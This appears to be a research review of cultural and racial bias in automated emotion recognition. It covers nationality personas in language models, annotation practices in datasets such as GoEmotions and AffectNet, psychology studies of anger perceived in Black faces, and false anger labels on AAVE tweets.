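A model could read a language well and still fail to predict how its speakers would react to an event. To test this in *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in six countries the same 400 questions, such as how they would feel if they didn't tip a waiter. At least five native speakers per country chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral, and the majority answer counted as correct. The majority answers in Germany and India matched on only 29% of the questions, and even the closest pairs of countries matched on only 55%.

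When the prompt was in English and named the country, GPT-4 matched the majority answer on 64% of questions for Mexico, 60% for the United States, 54% for Ethiopia and 40% for India. When the prompt was in Amharic, its score for Ethiopia fell to 29%. Naming the country in English prompts made little difference, adding 0 to 6 percentage points for the five countries outside the United States.

For two questions that Belay and colleagues chose as illustrations, GPT-4 predicted "anger" in all six countries, although the majority answer in several of them was "neutral". One question was about parents arranging a marriage without the person's input, and the majority in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico answered "neutral". The other was about an insult to someone's religion, and the majority in the United States, Germany and India answered "neutral". Judged against the annotators' majority answers,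 GPT-4 gave seven false anger labels. These don't give a false positive rate, because the questions were picked as examples.

The German answers should also be read with some caution. The majority answer was "neutral" for 87% of the questions, including one about being accepted to study medicine. German annotators may have understood the task differently from the others. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87% for Germany, while the best language model scored 72%.

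*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test with 14 emotions and seven languages. The researchers used three language models to find scenarios that people from different cultures were likely to interpret differently, such as white lanterns, which suggest mourning in East Asia but may look festive elsewhere. Native speakers then supplied the correct labels. Of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score on the text scenarios, at 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English and 30% in Japanese. Scores would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers selected scenarios on which models' answers varied by language.

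Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose unpleasant, agitated emotions (anger, disgust, fear and pain) 10.6 percentage points more often than native speakers did. GPT-4o instead leaned towards happiness, amusement and surprise. These figures don't separate anger from the other three emotions, but the contrast suggests that the tendency to identify anger too often varies by model and isn't an inevitable result of training on English.

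Prompting in the local language often lowered accuracy. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, correctly labelled 30% of the Japanese scenarios that included images when prompted in Japanese and 44% when prompted in English. *ArtECulture* (2026) reports that models were most accurate about the emotions artworks evoke in English-speaking culture, whatever the language of the prompt.

### The ISEAR survey

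Several studies of nationality rely on the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), which the psychologists Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott published in 1994. Nearly 3,000 students in 37 countries took part, according to *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026). The dataset researchers now use has about 7,670 events from 16 of those countries, translated into English.

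Participants in ISEAR described situations in which they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. The emotion labels therefore come from the people who had the emotions, which is rare in this field. But because the questionnaire covered every emotion, the dataset has about 1,095 events for each and can't show whether people in one country get angry more often than people in another. Each event also comes from one person, so if a Dutch student reported anger at how a friend was treated in jail, the dataset doesn't show what a Chinese student would have felt about it.

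The survey is also more than 30 years old and covers only students. Norms about marriage, work and family may have changed since then, and translation has removed much of the wording people in each country use to express emotion.

### Emotions assigned to 110 nationalities

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of nationality personas in *From Anger to Joy*. They told four models to answer as a person from one of 110 countries, 22 from each of five United Nations regions, and to name the main emotion that person would feel in each of 7,665 events from ISEAR. The models, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, were all small or low-cost models from 2024, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

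The first experiment works as a swap test because only the country in the prompt changed. The models could answer with any emotion word. They assigned shame more often to Asia-Pacific personas, and fear and joy more often to African ones. They assigned more embarrassment and regret to Western European personas, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern European ones.

Most of the differences were statistically significant, but with hundreds of thousands of answers, even a tiny difference can be significant. The pattern varied by model. Gemma attributed shame to Asia-Pacific and African personas at rates that did not differ significantly, and Llama linked frustration more with Latin America than with Eastern Europe. Llama also refused 27% of the prompts with a North Korean persona, compared with about 4% overall, and one of the refused events was a father's return home after a long illness.

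The researchers also asked for explanations. For the event "Heated discussion with spouse concerning new house", Llama gave these answers:

| Persona | Emotion | Llama's reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | Shame | The couple's failure to settle their differences goes against Confucian family unity |
| India | Frustration | Heated discussions are common because of family expectations, but keeping the peace matters |
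| United States | Anxiety | The argument might escalate or harm the relationship |

The Chinese and Indian personas react as representatives of a culture, while the American one worries about a marriage. In another example, where an employer makes a pass at the narrator at work, Gemma assigned anger to a Slovenian persona, disgust to a Malawian one and shame to a Chinese one. Its explanation for the shame was that the incident would dishonour the family. A counselling chatbot that made the same association could miss a Chinese woman's anger at being harassed.

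### Agreement with what people reported

In a second experiment, Kamruzzaman and colleagues limited the models to ISEAR's seven emotions and compared their answers with those of participants from 16 countries. The table shows the share of answers that matched, averaged over the four models.

| Emotion | Mean of 16 countries | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.93 | Australia, 0.85 | Zambia, 0.98 |
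| Sadness | 0.88 | China, 0.75 | Austria, 0.95 |
| Fear | 0.70 | China, 0.59 | Austria, 0.82 |
| Guilt | 0.70 | China, 0.47 | Australia, 0.87 |
| Disgust | 0.51 | Zambia, 0.31 | Spain, 0.70 |
| Anger | 0.50 | Sweden, 0.33 | Malawi, 0.66 |
| Shame | 0.39 | Australia and United States, 0.20 | Malawi, 0.65 |

On average, the models did as well on guilt as on fear, although the paper groups guilt with anger and disgust as poorly matched. They did much worse on anger, matching it in 65% of cases for the United States, 55% for India, 45% for Norway and 36% for China.

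The paper reports these figures as accuracy, but they appear to cover only the events for which participants reported the emotion in question, since that calculation fits the F1 scores reported alongside them. If so, the models missed 67% of the anger that Swedes reported and 34% of the anger that Malawians reported. The figures don't show how often the models labelled other emotions as anger. Mistral matched 52% of Swedish anger and GPT-4o-mini only 27%, but Mistral may have labelled events as anger more often regardless of what participants reported.

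Sweden's low score may also have little to do with Swedish personas, because each country's participants described different events. Turdubaeva and Lee separated the effect of the persona from that of the events by giving every persona the events from every country. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, on 350 events from each of 15 countries. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged only from 0.72 to 0.75 across personas, but from 0.62 (China) to 0.80 (Austria and Malawi) across the countries the events came from. On Swedish events, it scored between 0.68 and 0.70 with every persona.

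Their results also show that recognition of anger depends heavily on the model and the set-up. The Mistral model in their study recognised almost no anger, although Mistral-7B had matched anger better than the other three models in the earlier study. When their models missed anger, they often labelled it "sadness" or "disgust".

### Real norm or national stereotype

Some differences between personas may reflect real norms. On Chinese events, GPT-4o was most accurate with a Chinese persona, scoring 0.67 against an average of 0.62 for all personas. That gain of about 17 events in 350 may mean the persona added some useful knowledge. But matching the persona to the events' country didn't always give the best result. On American events, the American persona scored 0.72, below the Bulgarian persona's 0.75.

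The models' tendency to attribute more shame to people in Asia looks more like a stereotype than an ability to identify which events make them ashamed. The models found only 34% of the events that Chinese participants had labelled with shame, compared with 65% for Malawi and 55% for Brazil. For most of the 110 countries, ISEAR has no answers to compare with the models'.

Even a real difference between countries can produce a stereotype when a model applies it to individuals. Suppose that after a public argument, 45% of people in one country would mainly feel shame and 40% anger, while in another country the figures are reversed. A model that always chose the most likely emotion would predict shame for everyone in the first country and anger for everyone in the second. It would turn a 5-point difference in the percentage of people who feel angry into a 100-point difference, and be wrong about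 55% of the people in each country.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that models flatten variation within countries, but they didn't measure it. Doing so would require having many people in each country respond to the same event and comparing the spread of their answers with the spread of the model's. Belay and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both collected at least five answers per question in each country or language, but their main scores compare models only with the majority answer, so a model can score well without reflecting any of the minority's answers.

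## How people's judgments become training labels

An emotion recognition system trained on annotators' labels learns to predict the labels those annotators would give. If they see anger more readily in one group than in another, the system can learn the same tendency.

### From a Reddit comment to a label

In *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), raters labelled 58,009 English Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". They saw each comment without its author or forum, and were given a definition and a few examples of every emotion. Anger was defined as "a strong feeling of displeasure or antagonism", and annoyance as a milder form of it. Raters could choose several emotions but were told to pick only those they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed, and to choose "neutral" if they weren't sure of any.

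Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if no two of the three agreed on an emotion. Before training a model, the researchers deleted every label that only one rater had chosen, then dropped the 7% of comments with no labels left. A label could therefore be kept without a majority. If two of five raters thought a comment was angry and the other three each chose a different label, it went into the training data as angry. The researchers released all the individual ratings, including those for about 4,000 comments on which no raters agreed.

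Raters often disagreed about anger. Cohen's kappa was 0.31 for anger and 0.19 for annoyance, compared with 0.75 for gratitude, which people usually express by writing "thanks". The words most strongly associated with anger were "hate", "angry", "dare" and two forms of a common swear word. A model trained on these labels will probably learn to treat swearing as a sign of anger, which would lead it to mislabel people who swear cheerfully among friends.

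Demszky and colleagues also offered a shorter list based on Ekman's six emotions, which merged anger, annoyance and disapproval into "anger". They defined disapproval as having or expressing an unfavourable opinion, and the words associated with it included "disagree" and "nope". A polite disagreement could therefore get an anger label even though no rater had seen anger in it.

With the full list, their model, based on Google's BERT, identified 66% of the test comments that raters had labelled as anger. However, 64% of the model's anger labels were false by the dataset's own standard, because they did not match the raters' labels. These figures are for the whole test set and do not compare groups.

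All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users tend to be young men. To support their choice of raters, Demszky and colleagues cited evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. That evidence came from a study of tone of voice, so it doesn't show that the raters understood American slang or dialect in writing. The researchers also listed the raters' background among the biases likely to affect a trained model.

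Other projects record more about their annotators. For *TamilEmo* (2022), a dataset of Tamil comments, the researchers recruited student volunteers and asked about their gender, education and language of schooling to check that the group was diverse. They handled disagreements similarly, adding two annotators when the first three all chose different labels.

### One annotator per face

For *AffectNet*, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) collected over a million images of faces by entering phrases such as "furious young lady" into search engines in six languages. Twelve annotators hired at the University of Denver then labelled 450,000 of them. The researchers avoided online crowd workers, whose work varies in quality, and gave their own annotators a tutorial, practice images and feedback. They describe this training in detail but do not report the annotators' race or nationality. To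 save time and money, they had only one person label each training image, so no second annotator's label could correct a mistake.

To measure agreement, two annotators independently labelled another 36,000 images. They chose the same category for 60.7% of them. The table shows how often one annotator chose "angry" when the other chose each of the listed labels.

| One annotator's label | Share the other labelled angry |
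|---|---|
| Angry | 62.3% |
| None of the listed emotions | 16.9% |
| Disgusted | 13.1% |
| Afraid | 7.2% |
| Neutral | 4.8% |
| Sad | 4.0% |
| Happy | 0.5% |

AffectNet's "none" category was meant for people who looked tired, confused or focused, among other states, so annotators could use it for someone scowling in concentration. But when one annotator chose "none", the other agreed only 9.6% of the time and chose "angry" more often than that.

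These 36,000 images became the test set, so the researchers had to settle the disagreements. In 29.5% of the disagreements, one of the two labels matched the emotion in the original search phrase, and they used that label. In the rest, they picked one of the two at random. About 28% of the test images therefore have a randomly chosen label, and a system can be marked wrong for giving the same answer as a trained annotator.

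The search phrase isn't a very good tie-breaker either. Annotators labelled only 12.2% of the images from anger searches as angry, and 29.5% as happy. Many phrases also included a gender, age or ethnicity. If websites more often described neutral faces from one group as "furious", some of those descriptions could determine the labels.

Using scales instead of categories doesn't avoid the problem. Mollahosseini and colleagues' annotators agreed much better on valence (a correlation of 0.82) than on arousal (0.57), which is needed to tell anger from sadness. When a new group of people relabelled some of the images for *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021), agreement was again very high on valence but only medium on arousal.

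### Evidence that observers see more anger in Black faces

Annotators who label faces do much the same task as participants in psychology experiments on race and emotion. Several of these experiments measured prejudice with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words by pressing keys. For example, Black names might share a key with unpleasant words in one round and with pleasant words in another. People who sort faster when Black names are paired with unpleasant words get a higher score for implicit prejudice.

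Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003), in *Facing Prejudice*, showed 24 white American students short films of computer-generated faces changing from angry to happy. The Black and white versions had the same features and expressions but different skin tone and hair. Students pressed a key when they thought the anger had gone. Those with more implicit prejudice saw anger last longer on Black faces (a correlation of 0.46), but the link was almost absent for white faces (0.09). In a second experiment, another 24 students watched neutral faces become angry, and the more prejudiced students saw anger appear sooner on Black faces (a correlation of −0.42 with response time). Students' self-reported attitudes predicted neither result.

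The samples are so small that the true value behind the 0.46 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.73. The results also concern differences between observers. Hugenberg and Bodenhausen did not report that the students as a group saw more anger in Black faces.

Hutchings and Haddock (2008), in *Look Black in Anger*, tested 82 white British students with computer-generated faces, some racially ambiguous. For each face, the students named the emotion, rated its intensity from 1 to 9, and said whether the person was Black or white. The more prejudiced half rated racially ambiguous angry faces at 8.02 when they judged them to be Black and 7.45 when they judged them to be white, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The less prejudiced half showed no significant difference (7.73 and 7.85).

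These faces were angry, so the students were exaggerating anger that was already there. It's unclear whether a face looked angrier to them because they saw it as Black, or whether they were more likely to judge it Black because it looked angrier. Hutchings and Haddock found no such effect for faces that were clearly Black or white. They suggest that prejudiced students may have answered more carefully when race was obvious.

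Research on how people read children's faces provides more direct evidence of false anger labels. Halberstadt and colleagues (2020) asked 178 prospective teachers to identify emotions on the faces of Black and white child actors. According to *future teachers more likely to view black children as angry* (2020), a release from the researchers' university, NC State, participants were 1.36 times as likely to mistakenly see anger in a Black child's face as in a white child's.

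Participants with more measured bias were no more likely than others to wrongly judge Black children to be angry, but they were less likely to make that mistake about white children, which widened the gap between the two groups. If the same were true of annotators, dismissing the most prejudiced ones would narrow the gap mainly by increasing false anger labels for white children, and Black children would be mislabelled as often as before.

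In a follow-up by Cooke and Halberstadt, described by Reynolds (2021), 152 American parents judged 40 children's expressions, none of which was angry. Parents were more likely to call the Black children angry when they thought the children were older.

### Retests and contrary results

No exact repeat of the 2003 experiment seems to exist, but *Seeing No Pain* (Mende-Siedlecki, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar, larger one. In it, 140 American adults, none of them Black, viewed computer-generated male faces that changed in steps from neutral to angry, and said at each step whether the face was angry. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (fully angry), they first saw anger at 0.319 on Black faces and 0.314 on white ones, not a significant difference. They saw pain later on Black faces than on white ones (0.345 against 0.312), so the method could detect a racial gap of that size.

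As in 2003, the observers' attitudes mattered. Participants who rated Black faces as more threatening than white ones tended to see anger sooner on the Black faces, though the correlation was only about 0.2. Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues also cite a 2015 study that controlled for differences between the images and found instead that both Black and white observers had more difficulty recognising anger in Black faces.

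Axt, Bar-Anan and Vianello retested a related claim from 2004, that prejudiced people are more likely to see an ambiguous angry face as Black, in *The Relation Between Evaluation and Racial Categorization of Emotional Faces*. Their first study had data from about 3,750 people on this question. Participants judged 60.5% of the happy faces and 59.05% of the angry ones to be Black, a tiny difference that goes against the idea that people in general associate anger with Black faces. But participants with more negative attitudes towards Black people were more likely to judge the angry faces to be Black, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.26 depending on the measure. Unlike in the original study, openly reported attitudes also predicted this.

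*Masking our emotions* (2023), a study of medical masks, found that participants wrongly saw anger more often in white actors than in Black ones, with or without masks. The researchers had predicted the reverse. They point out that they used adult actors with clear, textbook expressions, while Halberstadt's team used children with subtler ones. Participants may rely more on stereotypes when an expression is hard to read.

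A null result for single faces may not apply to crowds. *Judgment of crowds as emotional increases with the proportion of black faces* found that participants were more likely to judge a happy or angry crowd as emotional when more of the faces were Black. The researchers tested whether this would happen even without differences in how people perceived individual faces.

The effect of prejudice also appears when Chinese observers judge white faces. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit Racial Attitudes Influence Perceived Emotional Intensity on Other-Race Faces*, tested 40 Chinese students who reported no direct contact with foreigners. Those with more implicit bias against white people tended to rate anger on white faces as more intense, relative to Chinese faces (correlation 0.47). They did the same for fear and sadness but not happiness, which suggests a general tendency to exaggerate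 an out-group's negative emotions.

The link between observers' attitudes and the anger they see has held up better than the claim that observers in general see more anger in Black people. The average gap appeared with children's faces but was absent or reversed in the two larger or newer tests with adult faces. The effect on a dataset therefore probably depends on who the annotators are and how ambiguous the faces are.

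### How a model could learn the bias

For a racial bias in annotators to become an error in software, several things have to happen:

1. **Annotators wrongly label one group angry more often.** Halberstadt and colleagues showed this for prospective teachers looking at children. The people who labelled GoEmotions and AffectNet may or may not have the same tendency, since neither research team describes testing for it.

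2. **The bias survives when researchers combine the labels.** With one annotator per image, as in AffectNet's training set, it passes straight through. Voting reduces it but doesn't remove it. Suppose each annotator wrongly sees anger in 10% of calm white faces and 13.6% of calm Black faces, which matches Halberstadt's ratio. If three annotators make mistakes independently and the majority wins, the error rates fall to 2.8% and 5.0%. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but a calm Black face is now 1.8 times as likely to get an anger label, instead of 1.36 times. If annotators tend to misread the same faces, voting will remove fewer of the errors.

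3. **The input reveals the group.** A photograph shows skin tone and facial features, and a message may show dialect. A model can't learn a bias from a cue that it never receives. For example, GoEmotions raters saw the names of people mentioned in comments, but the researchers hid those names in the released data.

4. **Training connects the group to the label.** During training, a program compares the model's scores with the annotators' labels and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. If similar expressions have anger labels more often on Black faces, the model can reduce its error by giving those faces higher anger scores. This follows from how training works, but the size of the effect depends on the data. With very few Black faces to learn from, the model may not pick up the pattern at all.

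5. **The test fails to reveal the problem.** This happens when the test labels come from the same annotators and so share their bias.

A cut-off can enlarge a small bias. Suppose 48% of annotators see anger in a certain frown on a white face, and 53% see anger in the same frown on a Black face. A model that learned these proportions exactly and labelled everything above 50% as angry would always label the frown angry on a Black face and never on a white one.

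This sequence is plausible, but none of these psychologists trained a model on their participants' judgments. Too few examples of a group, or differences in lighting and pose, could cause the same error, so a biased model doesn't prove that its annotators were biased. A direct test would be to train two identical models on the same images, one with labels from more prejudiced annotators and the other with labels from less prejudiced annotators, and compare their false positive rates.

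### Whose judgment should count as correct

Most datasets treat the judgment of several observers as correct. This makes sense when a system is meant to predict how a message will come across, because other people's perceptions are what matter then. It is also cheap, and combining several opinions removes many careless mistakes, though not those that most observers share. The term "observers" is also too vague, because eighty-two English speakers in India and twelve annotators in Denver are different audiences, and both may differ from the people who will read the message or meet the person.

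In-group annotators are more likely to know what a phrase or tone means in their community. *EmoMent* (2022), a collection of Facebook posts about mental health from two South Asian countries, used three Sri Lankan annotators with master's-level experience in clinical psychology. They spoke Sinhala and English and knew the online groups' slang. Dorn and colleagues also used in-group annotators, who spoke AAVE.

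A few annotators can't represent the whole community they come from. EmoMent covers two countries, but its annotators all came from one of them and had training that few people in either country have. Choosing annotators at random wouldn't solve the problem if there were only three. If 60% of a community thought a message sounded calm and 40% thought it sounded angry, the majority of three randomly chosen members would label it angry about 35% of the time. Members of a community may also disagree by age, region or class, and they may share some of the stereotypes that outsiders hold about them. Researchers may not know which community a person in an internet photograph belongs to, so they would have to guess before choosing annotators.

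**Self-report** is the obvious standard for a system that claims to detect what people feel. If a company says its software can tell when employees are angry, strangers agreeing that the employees look angry is not enough to support the claim. Self-report also keeps observers' prejudices from directly affecting the standard.

But people can misremember or misunderstand their feelings, and sometimes have reasons to hide them. A job applicant who is furious with an interviewer is unlikely to say so on a form. If members of one group are more reluctant to admit anger, a system that detects it equally well in everyone will appear to have more false positives for that group. Self-report can also be an unfair test when the message or recording contains no trace of the feeling. And it has to be collected at the time or soon afterwards, which is impossible for most existing datasets, including the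 photographs in AffectNet.

Some researchers think it's a mistake to choose a single correct label. If two of five annotators see anger, a dataset can record 40% instead of "angry" or "not angry", and a model can learn to predict that share. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023) takes this approach with several datasets, including GoEmotions. A handful of ratings gives only a rough estimate of what a larger population would think, so the paper's method combines ratings from similar items.

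Recording the percentage of annotators who chose each label keeps minority opinions that a vote would delete, and shows users when annotators disagreed about whether a message was angry. But some disagreement is just carelessness. The percentages also depend on who the annotators are. If four out-group annotators misread a message as angry and the only in-group annotator doesn't, the dataset will record 80% anger, which looks like strong agreement. To detect this, researchers would need to record who gave each label and some information about each annotator's background. Even then, a moderator or automated system that has to act on the message will need a cut-off, and someone will have to decide whose opinions count towards it.

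The best standard depends on what the system is supposed to do. A tool that warns customer service staff that their emails sound angry should be tested against customers' reactions, while one meant to measure patients' anger needs the patients' own reports. A study of racial bias would do better with more than one standard, because a gap in false anger labels that appears with out-group observers, in-group annotators and self-report is much harder to dismiss as a product of the labels.

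## Anger labels on African American Vernacular English

Most of what researchers know about false anger labels on AAVE comes from an audit of tweets that Dorn and colleagues published in November 2025. More studies have tested how software rates AAVE for offensiveness, sentiment and the writer's character. They rarely measure anger, but they help explain why software makes these errors.

### Measuring dialect in a tweet

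Dorn and colleagues began with 5.8 million geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They removed very short tweets and those with links, which left 2.7 million. Tweet data doesn't include dialect, so they estimated it from the text.

Their dialect-density score is the average of 15 features, each scaled from 0 to 1. Some are grammatical, such as "be" for a habit ("I be out every Friday"), "done" for a completed action ("she done left already") and a missing form of "to be" ("she a nurse"). Others are words or spellings, such as "finna" (about to) and "talmbout" (talking about).

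The invented tweet "She happy cause he finna call" leaves out "is" after "she" and uses "finna". If each feature counts as either present or absent, the tweet has 2 of the 15 features and scores 0.13. The GAE version, "She's happy because he's about to call", scores 0. The researchers classed a tweet as high in AAVE if it scored at least 0.07. On this simplified count, a tweet with one feature scores 0.067, just below the threshold, so a "high" tweet may have only two features.

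The score describes a text and can't identify the writer's race, and the software that detects grammatical features is less accurate on AAVE. Even so, the score correlated at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood a tweet came from, so it seems to capture something about how people there write.

### Error rates for anger and joy

Twelve annotators, four of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them high in AAVE. Three annotators were in-group and nine were out-group. They rated seven emotions in each tweet as absent, slight or strong, and counted annoyance, exasperation and envy as anger. Only the in-group annotators' labels counted for tweets high in AAVE, while both groups labelled the rest.

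Three of the seven models (a word list, Llama 3.1 8B and a small DeepSeek model) agreed with the annotators barely more than expected by chance. The paper compares error rates by dialect only for the other four. The table shows the false positive rates for anger for three of those four, leaving out Latimer, a variant of GPT-4o-mini with a similar gap between dialects.

| Model | Low in AAVE | High in AAVE | Ratio |
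|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 25% | 60% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-GoEmotions | about 10% | about 24% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 7% | about 21% | 2.8 |

The paper gives both rates only for SpanEmo. The approximate figures for the other models are calculated from the ratio and overall rate it gives for each. SpanEmo's overall rate of 37% is about a third of the way from 25% to 60%, so about a third of the tweets without anger were high in AAVE. GPT-4o-mini had the largest ratio, but it mislabelled far fewer of the tweets without anger that were high in AAVE than SpanEmo did.

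GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in tweets high in AAVE as in the others, although it missed only 9% of joyful tweets overall. SpanEmo missed joy 1.8 times as often. False disgust labels showed a gap like the one for anger in GPT-4o-mini (2.9 times as many), but not in SpanEmo. GPT-4o-mini's errors on AAVE leaned towards unpleasant emotions. It falsely labelled tweets as joyful 1.6 times as often when they were low in AAVE, whereas a general difficulty with AAVE should have produced more false joy labels in the tweets high in AAVE.

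Measuring only the share of SpanEmo's anger labels that were correct would hide the bias. SpanEmo caught 91% of the anger in the sample, and 49% of its anger labels were correct. Together with its false positive rates, these figures imply that annotators labelled nearly half of the tweets high in AAVE as angry, and about one in eight of the others. If SpanEmo caught real anger equally often in both groups, about 57% of its anger labels on tweets high in AAVE were correct, compared with about a third on the rest. A calm tweet high in AAVE was more than twice as likely as other calm tweets to get an anger label, but a moderator who opened only the flagged tweets would see no sign of bias against AAVE.

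### How well the result holds up

Very few people labelled the AAVE tweets. Two in-group annotators rated 76% of the tweets high in AAVE, and one rated the other 24%, while the remaining tweets had an average of 3.4 annotators. If an annotator overlooked anger that a model detected, the model's correct label counted as an error. Suppose the annotators overlooked anger in a tenth of the AAVE tweets they marked as calm, and the models detected all of it. SpanEmo's false positive rate on AAVE would fall only from 60% to about 56%, but GPT-4o-mini's would fall from about 21% to 12%, much closer to its 7% on other tweets.

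Mistakes on that scale seem unlikely. The in-group annotators agreed with one another more about anger than about any other emotion, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.50 among out-group annotators. Annotators split between no anger and strong anger on only four of the 406 tweets high in AAVE, though a tweet with a single annotator can't show disagreement.

Different people labelled the two sets of tweets. The in-group annotators marked more anger than the out-group annotators, both in AAVE tweets and overall, so the gap did not arise because they were less likely to label tweets as angry. If they alone had labelled every tweet, they would probably have found more anger in the tweets low in AAVE, which would have lowered the models' false positive rates on those tweets and widened the gap.

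The rule for combining labels is more of a concern. In one description, a single rating of "strong" was enough to count an emotion as present. A tweet with three or four annotators is more likely to get such a rating than a tweet with one or two, so false positives would look rarer in the tweets low in AAVE. Elsewhere the paper describes taking the most common rating, which would largely avoid this problem.

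The low cut-off of 0.05 for SpanEmo and RoBERTa-GoEmotions may have affected the size of their gaps, but it can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o-mini named emotions directly, without this cut-off, and had the largest ratio.

Profanity is harder to rule out. Two of the 15 dialect features are uses of the word "ass" and the n-word, so grouping tweets by this score puts more swearing in the AAVE group. The paper gives no error rates for tweets without profanity, or for GAE tweets with as much swearing as the AAVE ones. The models may be reacting to the dialect as a whole or mainly to a few words more common in it. A friendly message labelled as angry is misread in either case, but the remedy would be different.

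The core finding holds despite these objections. Measured against in-group readers' judgments, four models wrongly labelled AAVE-heavy tweets as angry more than twice as often as other tweets. The exact ratios are uncertain, especially for GPT-4o-mini, and the study can't show that AAVE grammar causes errors when there is no swearing. It also covers only one city, one platform and tweets more than a decade old.

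The neighbourhood result is weaker. The correlation of 0.27 between anger labels and the share of African American residents is a median across models. The median includes Llama 3.1, whose labels hardly agreed with the annotators', but not GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers ran on only 2,500 tweets. The correlation also counts all anger labels, not just false ones, and the annotators too found more anger in the AAVE tweets. Anger labels correlated more strongly, and negatively, with the share of white residents (−0.51). Many Los Angeles neighbourhoods are neither mostly white nor mostly Black, so part of the pattern may come from other varieties of English, such as Chicano English, or from differences in income.

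### Profanity and reclaimed words

Some words that signal hostility in GAE often signal emphasis or friendship in AAVE. "I divorced his ass" means "I divorced him", and a "random-ass bar" is a very random bar. Many Black speakers have reclaimed the n-word and use it for friends, although it remains a slur when outsiders use it. "You're a fool" can be banter. Dorn and colleagues also describe augmentation, in which speakers add words to make a sentence more entertaining. For example, "Get out of bed" becomes "Get your lazy behind out of bed".

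A model whose training data contains these words mostly in insults also lacks most of the information a friend would use to recognise a joke, such as who is speaking to whom and in what tone. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. It scored "What's up, bro!" at 7%, and the same greeting with "Wussup" and the n-word at 90%.

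Dorn and colleagues looked for this mechanism in their own data. For each annotator and model, they used regression, which estimates how much each dialect feature raises or lowers an emotion rating when the other features stay the same. They then averaged the size of the significant effects across emotions:

| Feature | In-group annotators | Out-group annotators | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
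| "Ass" as pronoun or intensifier | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Both features had larger effects on the models and the out-group annotators than on the in-group annotators. For anger, every feature the researchers reported was more strongly linked to the models' labels than to the in-group labels. This is modest support for the proposed mechanism. However, for the n-word, the models were much closer to the in-group annotators than to the out-group ones. Averaging only the significant effects also tends to exaggerate their size. In tweets with profanity, the two groups of annotators did not differ significantly in how often they marked anger.

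Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the role of swearing more directly. They trained two BERT-based classifiers, each on a different widely used set of labelled tweets, and ran them on tweets very likely to be in AAVE. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

| Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
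|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first classifier) | 96% | 64% |
| Abusive (second classifier) | 68% | 51% |
| Hate speech (second classifier) | 28% | 5% |

Swear words had a large effect, but the classifiers still labelled most of the tweets offensive without them. They labelled the edited tweet "Nah you my man bruh" offensive and abusive. Replacing the swear words fully removed the swearing and kept the meaning in only 78% of the 50 tweets that the researchers checked by hand. The tweets also had no human labels, so the percentages aren't error rates.

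Harris and colleagues then checked whether four kinds of AAVE grammar, such as habitual "be" and double negatives, made a harsh label more likely, and found little difference. But they compared AAVE tweets that had these features with AAVE tweets in general. A classifier that labelled all AAVE equally harshly would give the same result, so the test doesn't show that the grammar has no effect on the labels. Harris and colleagues note that showing this would require comparing each tweet with its GAE equivalent.

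### Parallels in toxicity and sentiment

Research on offensive language is a useful parallel because swearing influences both offensiveness and anger labels, and researchers have studied toxicity for longer. The two labels still differ, since a message can be offensive without being angry, or the reverse. Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on the same two sets of labelled tweets that Harris and colleagues later used. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of harmless AAVE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of harmless tweets in English more typical of white users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% of these groups, respectively, as abusive.

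These rates depend on the crowd workers' labels being correct, and the workers labelled AAVE offensive more often than other text. In the first set, the correlation between AAVE and the "offensive" label was 0.42. If AAVE speakers would consider some of those labels wrong, the classifier's real error rate on AAVE was higher.

Sap and colleagues also found a gap when they grouped people by race instead of dialect. In a set of tweets from survey participants who had reported their race, the first classifier labelled African American users' tweets offensive 1.5 times as often as white users' tweets. There were no correct labels to check these results against, so treating the gap as bias assumes that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive on average.

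The researchers then gave new annotators 1,351 tweets. Annotators who saw only the text judged that an AAVE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure was 33.1% when they also saw a note about the tweet's dialect and what it suggested about the writer's race. Some annotators may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, but the result suggests that part of the harshness came from not recognising the dialect.

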